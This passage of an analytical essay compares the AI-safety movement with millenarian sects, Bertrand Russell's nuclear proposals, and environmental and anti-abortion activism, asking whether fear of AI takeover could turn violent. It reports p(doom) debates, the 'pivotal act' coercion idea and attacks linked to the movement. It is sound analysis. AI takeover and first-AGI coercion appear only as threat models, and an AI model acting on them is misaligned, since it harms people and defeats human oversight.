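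Another reply is that AI forecasters state probabilities and revise them, while prophets name a day. The best forecasters do this, but a probability is harder to refute than a prophecy like Miller's, which failed overnight. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI takeover is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. After one year without a takeover, they should still give the 10% figure a 48% chance of being right, and after five years, 38%.

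Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check, and here the reply is stronger. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and reported that progress had been slower than they expected. But Asahara also revised his dates, so revision is reassuring only if evidence drives it and can move the date in either direction. An estimate of the probability of doom may also reflect someone's general picture of AI more than any calculation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which experts fell into two camps, seeing AI either as an uncontrollable agent or as a controllable tool. Those who had never heard of basic terms from AI safety research were less worried. This could be because the research persuades people who read it, or because only people who are already worried read it.

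Many people who fear extinction from AI say they don't promise paradise. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says he wants the public to understand the danger and put pressure on politicians. Others do hope for paradise. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, was good and that people should help bring it about. He later grew to fear it, but he still wants humanity to reach the stars. Nobody has good figures on how many members of AI safety groups share that hope.

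This reply weakens the comparison with religion more than it weakens Torres's argument. Someone who believes that AI will kill eight billion living people can weigh those deaths against the harm that force would do, without counting the digital minds that might someday fill the galaxy.

Torres's grouping of people is easier to criticize. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it have blood on their hands. Brennan later told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, which is far from expecting it to kill everyone or make them immortal. The philosopher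 Seth Lazar adds that the TESCREAL account leaves out other strands in the history of AI.

Brennan concedes that the label has some basis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that most people would find strange, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections that would surprise a medieval peasant. The groups also have a common history. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. But a shared history is poor evidence about who will use force. Menno Simons led some former followers of a prophet into pacifism, while Jan van Batenburg led other former followers of the same prophet into violence.

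Brennan also says that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the movement's disturbing thought experiments. Philosophers of many schools invent such cases to find the limits of a theory, and hardly anyone worried about AI bases that worry on a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Rationalists call it "getting off the crazy train" when they stop following an argument because it leads to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan gives a good reason to stop, which is that a person who thinks a genocide is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right.

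Brennan admits, however, that people struggle to say where they stop following an argument and why. Such restraint is less secure than the Quakers' rule, which did not depend on anyone noticing that an argument had gone too far. The reply shows that most members are restrained, but it doesn't show what would hold back someone who kept following the argument.

### Which warning signs are present?

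Beliefs about who should use force best separated violent millenarian movements from peaceful ones. Nobody in AI safety is waiting for God to stop the companies, so people have to act, but most say that any coercion should come from governments. The exception is the pivotal act, a strategy in which whoever builds AGI first would do the coercing. PauseAI and Stop AI have rules against violence that don't lapse as the expected date approaches. Members' private views may differ from their groups' public positions, and researchers have not measured the difference.

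AI safety circles are close-knit but not isolated. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. Truthdig reports that about ten effective altruists published a critique of their movement anonymously in January 2023 because they feared for their careers and funding. But members argue in public forums, seek converts and lobby politicians. Brennan has regularly gone to parties where half the guests thought the other half were driving humanity extinct, and people who go to such parties still treat those they blame as human beings.

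Ahmed and colleagues observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, so their findings may not apply to small groups that live together. The worst example of such a group is one that outsiders call the Zizians, which broke away from the Bay Area rationalists. Prosecutors have charged people linked to it with several violent crimes, including the killings of a landlord in California and a border agent in Vermont in January 2025. Neither victim worked on AI, so the killings are better evidence about the effects of isolation than about the effects of fearing extinction.

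Torres calls Yudkowsky and Bostrom charismatic leaders, and Ahmed and colleagues note that a fairly small group has an outsized influence on policy. *Democratising Risk* urges existential risk researchers to diversify their assumptions and make their judgements more democratic. But neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom can give orders as Asahara did, and Critch and Christiano publicly rejected Yudkowsky's plans and were not expelled.

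A loose movement has its own weakness, because its leaders can't restrain people they have never met. Religion News Service reported that the man accused of attacking Altman's house called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence in a podcast interview recorded three months before the attack. If he is guilty, Yudkowsky's opposition to private violence didn't stop him.

Few people who fear AI have given up on lawful means so far. Brennan notes that much of what Torres objects to is fundraising, joining governments and talking to journalists, which every social movement does. Senator Bernie Sanders held a filmed conversation with Yudkowsky in 2026, and others are pursuing legislation, a treaty and a lawsuit. Kirchner is the only known activist who reportedly gave up on peaceful methods. Müntzer gave up on them after the princes declined to act, and more activists could do the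 same if the lawful efforts fail while the forecasts grow shorter.

Outsiders are suspicious of the movement but hardly persecute it. In September 2026 the investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in the American Prospect that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. A job advertisement listed "activism", alongside terrorism and crime, among the global threats that a new intelligence specialist would track. In a 2025 podcast interview, before the attack on Altman's house, one of the company's security managers said that an early warning about a protest had let staff take an executive to a hotel's service entrance. Anthropic also keeps files on "persons of interest" and reports some of them to the police. It did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment.

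The company has real threats to deal with, and steering an executive around a protest harms nobody. Treating activism as a category of threat is riskier, because peaceful critics may conclude that the company sees no difference between them and an arsonist. Barker's "deviance amplification" begins with such small steps. Companies could also lose useful warnings, like the one they received about Kirchner, because people who think a company's security team keeps files on them may be slower to call it.

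The movement can also easily revise a failed date, because most forecasters give a range of years and MIRI's case for a treaty names no deadline. Some people may have changed careers or stopped saving for old age because they expect the end soon, and they would find a later date harder to accept, but the evidence for this is anecdotal. Vague dates also make failure harder to recognize. The Millerites could see on 23 October 1844 that their prediction had failed, but someone who expects superintelligence "soon" may never reach a day when that is clear.

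### Comparisons outside religion

The early nuclear age resembles the AI debate more closely than Münster does, because scientists were warning about a real technology and states were competing to build it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell feared that a war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilisation. So while only the United States had the atomic bomb, he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. Scholars dispute how far he was willing to go, but in 1959 he acknowledged that he had supported such threats.

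Russell's deadline for coercing the Soviet Union was its first bomb, because threats would be far more dangerous after that. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Russell later became a leader of the campaign for nuclear disarmament, and in 1961, aged 89, he spent a week in prison for civil disobedience. He still thought nuclear war might be near, so his fear alone can't explain why he had once favoured coercion. He had favoured it when it seemed likely to work, and the same reasoning is behind using the first AGI before rivals catch up.

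Others responded to nuclear weapons by building institutions instead. An international agency began inspecting civilian nuclear programmes in the late 1950s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. President Kennedy had worried in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, the treaty took effect 25 years after Hiroshima, and people who expect superintelligence in 2027 do not think they have that much time. The treaty's founders also had the advantage, which AI safety lacks, that nobody doubted the bomb worked.

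Brennan uses this history to defend Yudkowsky, arguing that policymakers have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945. That is true, but they mostly threatened war to deter attacks on their own countries and allies. Threatening war to stop another country from acquiring a technology is closer to what Russell proposed, and governments have done it much less often. Brennan's stronger point is that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which Brennan doubts anyone could enforce without some threat of military force.

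A mostly peaceful movement can produce sabotage without leaders or a fixed date for catastrophe, as radical environmentalism did. In 1998 members of the Earth Liberation Front burned down buildings at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado, causing about $12 million in damage. The group worked in small independent cells and told members to avoid harming people. Data centres are similar targets, since an attacker could claim to be destroying only equipment. But the arsonists were trying to stop environmental harm they could already see, so their case provides little evidence about the effect of a deadline.

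The anti-abortion movement had no deadline either, because its members believed the killing was happening every day. In the late 1980s, tens of thousands accepted arrest for blocking clinic doors. Murders of doctors began in 1993, soon after the Supreme Court reaffirmed the right to abortion and voters elected a president who supported it. The timing suggests that some in the movement had given up on lawful means, although arson and bombings had begun well before.

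People who killed abortion doctors could also believe that each death would prevent particular abortions. After an activist murdered George Tiller in Wichita, Kansas, in 2009, his clinic closed and the city had no abortion provider for almost four years. AI companies can replace a chief executive much more easily than Wichita could replace Tiller, so Yudkowsky's argument that killing would not work is stronger for AI than it would have been there.
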